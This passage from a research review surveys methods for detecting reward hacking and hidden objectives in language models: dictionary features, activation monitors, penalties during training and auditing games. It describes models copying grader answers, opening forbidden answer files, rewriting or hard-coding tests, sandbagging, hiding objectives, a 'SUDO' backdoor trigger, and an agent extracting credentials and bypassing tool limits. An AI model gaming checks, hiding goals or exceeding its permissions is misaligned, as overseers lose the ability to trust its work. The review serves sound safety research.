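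This study comes closer than the others so far to finding shortcuts that nobody had named, because the researchers needed only the errors and no theory about their cause. But they didn't name the shortcuts afterwards. They suggest that the features reflect things like style, step length and stock phrases, but give no descriptions to support this. The selection rule could also pick up legitimate features. It compares highly scored wrong steps with all other steps, including low-scoring ones, so any feature that is associated with high scores may pass.

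The rule is also easy to satisfy when there is a lot of data. With 10,000 wrong steps and many more normal ones, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would be enough. The dictionary whose training curve they show was hardly sparse. About 3,600 features were active at a time, too many for a person to read through for each token, compared with 64 in SAFER.

Song and colleagues did not train a policy on the adjusted scores. Picking the best of a few candidates puts some optimization pressure on a reward model, but much less than reinforcement learning, which can change the candidates themselves.

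*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) creates the mistakes deliberately. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them until the ranking flipped. In some pairs, GPT-4o reworded the parts of the text to which the score was most sensitive. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and a line calling the worse one helpful and safe. They also tested a model trained to reverse its preferences whenever the word "SUDO" was in the prompt.

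They tried two repairs that use a dictionary at layer 12. One mutes the features whose strength rises most when the text is altered. The other learns a correction to the score from all the features at once. On a public dataset of conversations about harmful topics, the results were as follows, with the share of flipped rankings restored before the slash and the share of unaltered pairs still ranked correctly after it:

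| Alteration | Reward model | Muting features | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 29.5% / 85.8% | 20.5% / 93.8% |
| Added phrases | Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 25.2% / 83.9% | 81.3% / 96.1% |
| Trigger word | Deliberately poisoned, 7 billion parameters | 95.1% / 95.6% | 21.3% / 97.7% |

Muting worked very well for the trigger word and poorly for everything else. The trigger word is a compact cue, like the written words that Joseph and colleagues ablated in CLIP. A change of wording probably affects many features slightly. The learned correction did better on the added phrases, but it is a linear probe on the dictionary and doesn't need the features to be interpretable.

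The added phrases are also a questionable example of an error, because a sensible person might well trust an answer less if it comes with a warning that it may be harmful or misleading.

The same study found that a small classifier could detect the reworded pairs with 94.6% accuracy from dictionary features but only 50.9% from the raw activations. This appears to contradict Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that dictionaries rarely beat ordinary probes. Part of the difference may come from averaging over the response. A feature's strength is set to zero on tokens where it is inactive before the averaging, so a brief signal survives, whereas positive and negative values in the raw activations would cancel it out. The paper reports that the advantage held against further baselines.

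In this study, the researchers chose the shortcuts and then looked for the features, so the results provide little evidence about discovering unknown shortcuts. They left monitoring a policy during training to future work.

### Training a policy on the repaired reward

Of these studies, only Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, went on to retrain a policy. They assumed that the auditor has no access to the original reward model and can only sample from the policy before and after training. They therefore reconstructed the reward from the change in behaviour:

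1. For each prompt, sample one response from the trained policy and four from the original.
2. Train a new reward network to pick out the trained policy's response.
3. Train a dictionary on that network's last activation and compute each feature's contribution to the score.
4. Find the features whose contributions are unusually high on known examples of hacking.
5. Train the policy further on a reward that leaves out or penalises those features.

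In step 2, a response's probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all five responses. If the trained policy's response scores 2 and the other four score 0, its probability is 7.39 ÷ 11.39, or 65%. Only differences between scores for the same prompt affect these probabilities, so the method can't recover the reward's absolute level. That level isn't needed, because a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt.

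Across five known reward models, the reconstruction's ranking of responses had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ranking. GPT-4 also preferred answers from new policies trained on the reconstructed rewards almost as often as answers from the original policies.

Beigi and colleagues then tested three known kinds of hacking in Llama 2 policies with 7 billion parameters: a synthetic case in which a second reward model stood in for true quality, padded answers, and refusals of harmless requests. They found 22 features for padding, which GPT-4o's descriptions linked to elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and long lists. The combined contribution of the selected features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91. The abstract mentions precision above 90%, but this figure doesn't appear in any of the result tables.

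Penalising the features during further training reduced all three hacks. In the synthetic case, the gap between measured and true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41, while the true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the policy still refused 91.2% of harmful ones, slightly more than before. The best existing method in the comparison left a gap of 1.08 and a refusal rate of 14.5% on harmless requests.

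This is the strongest result in the group because it shows that removing features from a reward can change what a policy learns. It isn't evidence that the method can discover unknown hacks, because step 4 needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack. The researchers say the method found the patterns without being told what to look for, but they acknowledge that needing these examples limits its use against unexpected behaviour.

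The comparison with existing methods may also be unfair, since they did not have those examples. The paper omits the obvious baseline, an ordinary classifier trained on the same few hundred examples, with its output subtracted from the reward, so it's unclear how much the dictionary contributed. Padding and needless refusals are also among the hacks that Marks would leave to ordinary training.

An auditor without examples could still use the first three steps. The reconstructed reward describes how training changed the policy, so the auditor could read the features with large contributions to it, as in SHIFT. This would test whether someone could spot an unknown hack from the feature descriptions alone, which none of these studies tried.

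### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users, is a harder test of readable descriptions. Fel and colleagues studied models that become sycophantic during direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They attribute the sycophancy to the overall structure of the preference data rather than to any single example.

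Suppose, for example, that the preferred response is the more agreeable one in 52% of 100,000 pairs. With no real tendency, chance would typically move that figure only about 0.16 points from 50%, so a 2-point excess is a very strong signal for training to pick up. In a sample of 200 pairs, the typical chance error is about 3.5 points, so someone reading them couldn't distinguish 52% from 50%. They also couldn't solve the problem by deleting bad examples, because the judgement in each pair might be reasonable.

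Fel and colleagues report that changing only the data or only the loss did not prevent the sycophancy. Their reliance penalty, applied to the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It did so on the same preference data and preserved general capabilities. After training, a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept, so the models still represented it.

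The penalty needs a direction for sycophancy, so someone must already suspect sycophancy. A researcher might notice it by inspecting a dictionary, but a weak tendency spread over thousands of pairs may not be visible in the few passages that activate a feature most strongly. A label based on those passages may describe their topic or style instead. The tendency may also have no feature of its own, as seemed to be the case for emergent misalignment, where principal components worked better than dictionary features.

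Statistics over the whole dataset are more promising. SAFER's contrast score adds up a feature's strength over every pair, so it could rank a sycophancy-related feature highly even if no single pair looked suspicious. The auditor would still have to work out what the feature does, for example by writing pairs of responses that differ only in whether they agree with the user, then checking whether the feature and the score both change. But the auditor would write those pairs only if they had already thought of agreement as a possible cue.

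## Experiments on language models that reward hack

The studies of reward models looked for shortcuts in the score, while other researchers have looked for reward hacking in the policy itself. An agent may do something that did not appear in any preference pair.

### How often agents hack

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models a command line, a Python interpreter and tasks such as cleaning data, tracing an error through server logs and speeding up a program. Every task had an honest solution, but also loopholes of a kind common in real test set-ups. In one task, the agent had to extract matching record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied the answers, using two tool calls in total.

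Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited a loophole on the standard tasks, while o3 did so in 11.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning, did so in 0.6%. The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. When Thaman made the tasks harder to do honestly without changing the loopholes, the rate rose for all 13 models, to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models and 22.3% for R1-Zero. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may not hold for newer ones.

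Thaman's software identified these hacks from logs of commands and files, without looking inside the models. Among the models that show their reasoning, 72% of the hacking episodes included an open explanation of the exploit, usually describing it as a way to save time. Simple precautions, such as hiding the grader's files and checking each step, cut the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved stayed at about 83%. Dictionaries would matter for hacks that leave no trace in the logs, since a benchmark scored from logs misses them.

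### A hacking monitor built on a dictionary

In March 2026, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao tried to detect hacking while a model is still writing its answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* covers three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. For each of them, the researchers built a monitor as follows:

1. Fine-tune one version of the model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game a scoring rule.
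2. Train a sparse autoencoder with a hidden layer of 8,000 features on activations from both versions, for each of the last four layers.
3. Compress the feature strengths with principal component analysis, and train a logistic regression to tell which version the activations came from.
4. Average the resulting probabilities over all the tokens and the four layers, and flag the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

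They then tested the monitor on model versions it had not been trained on, which were fine-tuned on mixtures of hacks and ordinary instructions. GPT-4o labeled which answers were hacks. The table shows how well the monitor's flags matched those labels, as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Hacks in the fine-tuning data | Falcon3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
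|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were hacks. If GPT-4o judged 80% of a version's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 0.89. The perfect scores in the top row are also odd, because if a version never hacks and the monitor never flags its answers, the F1 score for hacks is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

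The monitor's signal changed over the course of an answer, and the pattern differed between models. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's hacking probability started high and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late if it had seen few hacks in fine-tuning and was more even if it had seen many. These patterns were much the same whether the reasoning took 64 tokens or 512. A developer could therefore stop a hack early more easily with Llama than with Qwen.

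Asking for reasoning also raised the average probability in the Llama and Falcon versions trained on 5% or 10% hacks, but not in the versions trained on no hacks.

The same method worked on three models, each with its own autoencoders and classifiers trained on that model's activations. This is what the paper means when it describes the monitor as generalising across model families. The researchers tested transfer from the two extreme versions of a model to versions that mixed the same two kinds of training, which is much easier than transfer to a new model or a new kind of hack.

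### Hacking, or the version that hacks

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logistic regression in step 3 was trained on labels for which version was running. Every token from the hacking version was labelled as hacking, including tokens in honest answers. In this training data, hacking and the identity of the version are almost fully confounded, like profession and gender in the biographies. The classifier may have learned to recognise hacking, but it may equally have learned the tone or typical phrasing of one fine-tuning dataset, which would make the monitor itself a case of Clever Hans behaviour.

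The monitor's average probability rose with the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data, which both explanations predict. A better test would compare hacked and honest answers from the same version of the model to the same prompt. The comparison with GPT-4o is closer to this test because it used judgments of individual answers, but the F1 scores don't show whether the monitor ranked a version's hacks above its honest answers.

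Nagilla (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, used rewards to choose the training data for a dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of its features separated good reasoning from bad very clearly, but they mostly tracked whether the solution was finished. Of the good solutions, 99% ended with a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and three such formal cues were enough to distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of 0.70.

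Jiang and colleagues ran the better test, although without a dictionary. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by one model, Qwen3 8B, which had up to three turns to write code, run the tests and revise. A language model labelled 136,900 attempts according to whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded answer. The rest had failed the visible tests without changing them, so a simple rule labelled them as free of shortcuts. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on Qwen3 8B's raw activations and measured whether they ranked shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem. The classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.997 when combined with a few features of the final code.

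The detectors' performance depended heavily on the labels. When the researchers labelled only *successful* hacks as positives, the detectors' AUROC for shortcut attempts in general was 0.133 to 0.650 on problems where the model could edit the tests, so some were far worse than guessing at detecting failed attempts to cheat. When the researchers labelled all attempts as positives, the range was 0.962 to 0.998.

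However, 98.2% of the shortcuts on those problems involved changing the tests, which anyone can check by comparing two files. The result shows that activations distinguish hacked from honest work within one policy, but not that they reveal hacks people couldn't otherwise see.

It is also unclear what the dictionary adds, because Wilhelm and colleagues report no comparison with the same classifier trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes trained on dictionary features seldom beat ordinary ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect reward hacking to be an exception. A dictionary could still be useful if people read the features the monitor depended on, but the monitor blends those features in step 3, and Wilhelm and colleagues don't say what any of them represent.

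Even a list of those features might not explain the behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, then studied a probe that detects truth in the model. They ranked dictionary features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating 54 features that ranked highly in both changed 27% of the answers, while ablating sets of 54 features that only the probe used changed about 6%. An auditor who ablated the features that a hacking monitor relied on might disable the monitor without stopping the hacking.

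### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor can also skip the classifier and check which features became more active during the model's training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that CAFT reduced. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one such model suggested robbing a bank.

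They had a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations before it became a chat model. They gave 44 open-ended prompts to the models before and after fine-tuning and computed, for each feature,

shift = average strength after − average strength before

The researchers kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. For ten features, adding the direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

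The toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones, though this is not very surprising because the researchers had picked the feature using many of the same models. More usefully, the feature could give a warning before the usual test did. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, while the share of misaligned answers to the 44 prompts was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25% of the fine-tuning data for health advice and 75% for code.

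The 44 prompts used in the comparison existed because earlier researchers had discovered emergent misalignment. To check whether the method would have worked without that knowledge, the team repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so someone who read 100 feature descriptions would have come across them. This is good evidence that a dictionary can point towards an unexpected change. But to confirm that a feature matters, the researchers steered it and measured misalignment, which requires a test for the bad behaviour.

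Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit. The behaviour was known, common and simple to grade, and the fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that a feature for bad behaviour was likely to be among the largest changes. The problem was also easy to fix with ordinary training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in a model that had learned to write insecure code.

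A longer training run would change many features for harmless reasons. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice will use more medical words. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares fine-tuning on bad advice with fine-tuning on good advice, so that changes due only to the subject matter cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for medical terms rises by 0.6 in both cases, while a feature for villains rises by 0.5 with bad advice and doesn't change with good advice. Subtracting the good-advice change from the bad-advice change leaves 0 for medical terms and 0.5 for villains. This method requires a matching set of good examples. To have one for a real reinforcement learning run, a developer would already need a reward that the policy couldn't hack.

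Features that become less active also matter, and an auditor who looks only for new and sinister features would miss them. A follow-up from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. The one with the largest drop was active at the start of the assistant's replies and on explanatory web pages. Restoring it brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making the answers incoherent.

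### Persona features after training on flawed rewards

Emergent misalignment usually comes from imitating bad examples, but Wang and colleagues also tested models that learned from flawed rewards. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became broadly misaligned, especially when its earlier training had left out safety data. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on what it called a "bad boy persona".

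A second experiment is closer to real reward hacking than training with a grader that rewards wrong answers on purpose. A model from the o3-mini family was trained on programming tasks with a grader that didn't detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, it hacked the tests about 80% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but it became more likely to confidently give answers that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

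The dictionary was for GPT-4o, so the researchers could not apply it to this model. Instead, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 written examples of hacked tests. This version also scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest code and less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

The dictionary therefore gave a sign of trouble that the standard test missed, but so did the behavioural tests for deception and for removing safety checks. An auditor also could not have learned from a more active "toxic persona" feature that the model was rewriting tests. The researchers then looked for features that became more active on the prompts from those behavioural tests. They found one for conversations in which somebody lies and one for descriptions of crimes, and steering with either made the deceptive behaviour more common. These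 features describe side effects of learning to hack, and none of the reported features describes the hack itself.

All the dictionary evidence here comes from a model that learned hacks by copying them. A policy that discovers a hack by trial and error during reinforcement learning might change in other ways, and this study did not compare such a policy's features before and after it learned the hack.

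### Lowering the reward for a known hack

Fel and colleagues, whose reliance penalty reduced the influence of chest drains, used a different kind of penalty on an agent that hacks. They trained the language model Qwen3.5 9B by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The agent read the numbers from one file. A second file contained the exact target, which the agent was told not to open. The prompt gave only a range that included the target. A correct solution on attempt n earned

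reward = 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ n

so a solution on the first attempt earned 1 and one on the second earned 0.9.

Under ordinary training, the share of runs in which the agent opened the forbidden file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving, meaning solving without opening the file, fell to zero. Fel and colleagues then subtracted an internal score from the reward. At every token, they measured how far the activation pointed along a direction associated with hacking, and took the highest value in the run, M. They compared it with the other runs in the same group of 32:

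new reward = reward − λ × (M − group average of M) ÷ (group standard deviation of M)

In these experiments, λ was at most 0.4. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a run opens the file, solves the problem on the first attempt, and has an M one standard deviation above average. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.6. The reward for an honest run that needs two attempts and has an M one standard deviation below average rises from 0.9 to 1.3, so training now favours the honest run.

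With this change, the agent had almost stopped opening the file after about ten updates, and the rate of honest solving reached 0.96–0.98. Using a random direction instead had no effect. Discarding the runs that opened the file worked in only one of three attempts.

The direction came from labelled examples, not from a dictionary. In one version it was a linear probe trained on examples of forbidden and permitted file access. In the other it was a difference of means, the average activation on hacked solutions to programming tasks minus the average on correct ones. Both methods required someone to know about the hack, or at least about similar hacks, and to collect examples. A developer could also have used the log to find the runs in which the agent opened the file and subtracted a fixed penalty from them, but the comparisons did not include this method.

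The game also made honest play more rewarding than many real tasks do. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so an agent that noticed this (arguably another shortcut) could earn the full reward without cheating. The penalty therefore only had to make the agent prefer one of two equally rewarding strategies. If honest work earned less than the hack, the penalty would also have to offset the difference in reward.

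The effect carried over to a game that the agent had not trained on. In 512 chess puzzles, a forbidden file contained the best move:

| Training on Countdown | Opened the forbidden chess file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Reward minus internal score | At most 0.4% | 48–71% |

The highest figure came from computing the internal score with a separate model whose weights stayed fixed. The chess result suggests that the agent learned something broader than avoiding one file name, though both games involve a forbidden file with the answer in it.

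Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. In general, training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable.

### Detecting hacks with less knowledge of them

Both penalties depended on labelled hacks. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) instead started from a general idea of what hacking is and wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, a worker whose bonus depends on closed support tickets closes them without fixing anything in one sentence and fixes the problem properly in the other. Wu and Tang averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and used the other 20 to check it.

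They then trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests. The shortcut direction separated hacked from other solutions with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance. Reducing the reward for solutions with a high shortcut score had the following effect:

| | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.2 3B |
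|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate, no penalty | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Hacking rate, penalty from a language model that reads the solution | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Hacking rate, penalty from the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The direction did somewhat better than the language model, but both left a lot of hacking.

The experiment also shows why one audit during training is not enough. At first, the models rewrote the tests badly and still failed them. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with print statements that always passed. An auditor who checked only at step 20 would have seen models that appeared to have stopped rewriting the tests.

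A third method doesn't need a named concept. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied hacks that don't show in the written reasoning. In their mathematics task, for example, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. For each response, they computed how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely, and compressed the result into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. They sorted the fingerprints into two clusters and used a language model to judge which cluster looked like hacking, based on the 16 most typical responses in each.

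On programming and logic problems, this method had an F1 score of around 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the better of two existing methods. On the mathematics task, it also beat an ordinary linear classifier on activations at most stages of training. Removing suspected hacks from the training data for the same task raised genuine accuracy from 30.5% to 37.1%, still short of the 48.4% from training without the hidden answers.

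This method is the most similar of these to SHIFT, since it groups examples without labels and leaves the judgement to a person. Like Kuhn's search for shortcuts in image classifiers, it always makes two clusters, even if the model never reward hacks. It also did worse when more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

The dictionary studies and the agent studies do not overlap. In the table, a hack counts as known if the method used examples of it or of similar hacks.

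| Study | Was the hack known in advance? | Did it use a dictionary? | Was the model a multi-step agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues (persona features) | Yes | Yes | No, in the dictionary experiments |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, up to three turns |
| Fel and colleagues (Countdown and chess) | Yes | No | Yes |
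| Wu and Tang | Only the general idea of a shortcut | No | No |
| Wang, Pham and colleagues (gradient fingerprints) | Not by the language model that labelled the clusters | No | No |

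## Audits where the hidden behaviour is unknown

Most of the experiments on agents started from a hack that somebody could already describe. A developer about to release a model doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Researchers simulate this situation with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and others look for it without knowing what it is.

### A model with a hidden objective

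In the best-known game, from the 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts 52 habits in a replica of this model, all serving the single goal of scoring highly with a reward model. One of the original model's habits was recommending bottled water too often. An auditor who noticed only that habit would have found a harmless quirk and missed the objective behind it.

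*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three detected the hidden objective. People can therefore sometimes uncover this kind of reward hacking without a description of it. But the number of successful teams is weak evidence of how much a feature dictionary contributed, because four teams are too few for comparing tools, auditors differ in skill, and nobody can repeat the audit after learning the answer.

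In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* dealt with this by replacing the people with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent suspected from an interpretability tool's output that the model over-recommended bottled water, and then confirmed it. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

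Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to the agent winning the game. This is better evidence for interpretability tools than the teams' success, although the researchers also used this game while developing the agent, so its scores may be too high. The data search may also have had an unusual advantage, because part of the model's training consisted of synthetic documents, where a search can find direct descriptions of the behaviour. When a policy discovers a hack by trial and error, the only record is the runs in which it hacked.

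### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, because a single planted goal can't show which tools work in general. Some of the behaviours are obvious in ordinary conversation, such as flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. One is a standard reward hack, in which the model hard-codes the answers to a program's tests and presents the result as a complete solution.

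Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, in two ways. The stricter method, KTO, rewards evasive answers and also penalises confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made up to ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. Each set of tools had 16 attempts at every model. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers measured what each extra tool added:

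| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's activations. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation markers. User persona sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of its answer. A second language model, the helper, writes many varied prompts for the tool being used. Without the helper, the agent mostly failed to use the tools well.

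The dictionary provided little benefit for any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 generic prompts through the audited model, listed the 50 most active features at each token, and discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in plain language, were among the strongest internal tools. On the easiest group of models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

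The dictionary did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism towards AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one such model, the agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. The dictionary helped because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle, and in 15 with prefilling or text completion and a helper.

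The result for the hard-coding models is more worrying for anyone hoping to catch reward hacks this way. The dictionary's features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the right subject. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not work out that the model was faking solutions. The features described the subject of the text the model was reading, so the agent still had to guess how the model behaved.

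AuditBench may underestimate dictionaries for two reasons. Its auditor, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time, and a better one might get more from the same list of features. The tool also showed the most active features, whereas OpenAI's persona study looked for features whose activity had changed during training. A developer can make that comparison because it has the earlier version of its own model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite separate work in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data much better than one that only asked questions.

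### Asking the model with an introspection adapter

Another approach skips features and trains the model to describe its own habits. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model. Shenoy and colleagues started from one model, M, and trained hundreds of adapters that each gave it a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making spelling corrections that introduce new errors. They then trained one more, the introspection adapter, to work with all of them. In the notation of *Introspection Adapters*, the training examples come from

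M + behaviour adapter i + introspection adapter → description of behaviour i

Only the introspection adapter changes during this stage. Because the same introspection adapter is used with every behaviour adapter, it can't memorise one description and has to learn to draw the answer from how each behaviour adapter changed the model. An auditor can then add the introspection adapter to a model with an unknown behaviour and ask the model whether it does anything unusual.

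On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the best older method in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison and 44% for the best internal tool. The lead over the best older method may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues themselves reported 58.0% for text completion with a helper.

The replica of the model with the hidden objective was a harder test. With the adapter, its answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of its 52 habits, but none revealed that it was trying to please reward models. An auditor would still have had to infer that objective from the habits.

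The adapter also reports behaviours that don't exist. On a model with no planted behaviour, it tends to describe ones from its own training set. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models from a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, which had been trained to underperform deliberately on tests. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with a false-positive rate of 15.8% on the AuditBench models. The difference is real, but an auditor couldn't conclude much from any one answer.

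For reward hacking, the adapter has an advantage over a dictionary because it describes the model's behaviour in a sentence that an auditor can test. Its main disadvantage is that researchers trained it on planted behaviours. When they planted a behaviour in the starting model before training the adapter, the share of answers that described it fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Habits that a model acquired early in training may therefore be hard to detect with the adapter.

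### Dictionaries in Anthropic's pre-release assessments

Anthropic has used dictionaries on models that it was about to release. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes Anthropic experimenting with dictionary features, activation oracles and another internal method as practical tools in its alignment assessment. By April it was using features to monitor training. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic did this:

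1. Choose features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and add others that had come up in earlier investigations.
2. Sample transcripts from training at intervals and record each feature's highest strength in each one.
3. Flag a transcript if that strength is in the top 1% for a reference set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and remove groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept.
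5. Review the most worrying groups by hand.

Step 3 sets each feature's threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If there were 100 features and their false alarms were independent, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag, so the method depends heavily on steps 4 and 5.

One flagged transcript looks much like the start of a reward hack. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for anything related to how its task was scored, and the model found files with the grading criteria. In another transcript, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools provided, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active.

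These are the best examples so far of a dictionary pointing to hack-like behaviour in a real agent that nobody had trained to misbehave. They are still weak evidence that the dictionary was necessary, because the search for grading files is visible in the model's commands and a language model reading the transcripts might have flagged it too. The dictionary may have added more in a third case, where a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. The result was valid, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model considered the plan. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

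The card also describes how a feature's label can mislead an auditor about its effect. In one session, the model lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening the feature made the model use ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also reduced the attempts to extract credentials, because the model more often refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and the fact that it is wrong.

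Anthropic then compared the model before and after the later stages of training. Cheating on tasks was one of the two kinds of misbehaviour that increased most. The researchers could not trace the increase to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. A plain text search sometimes worked better, finding training examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour.

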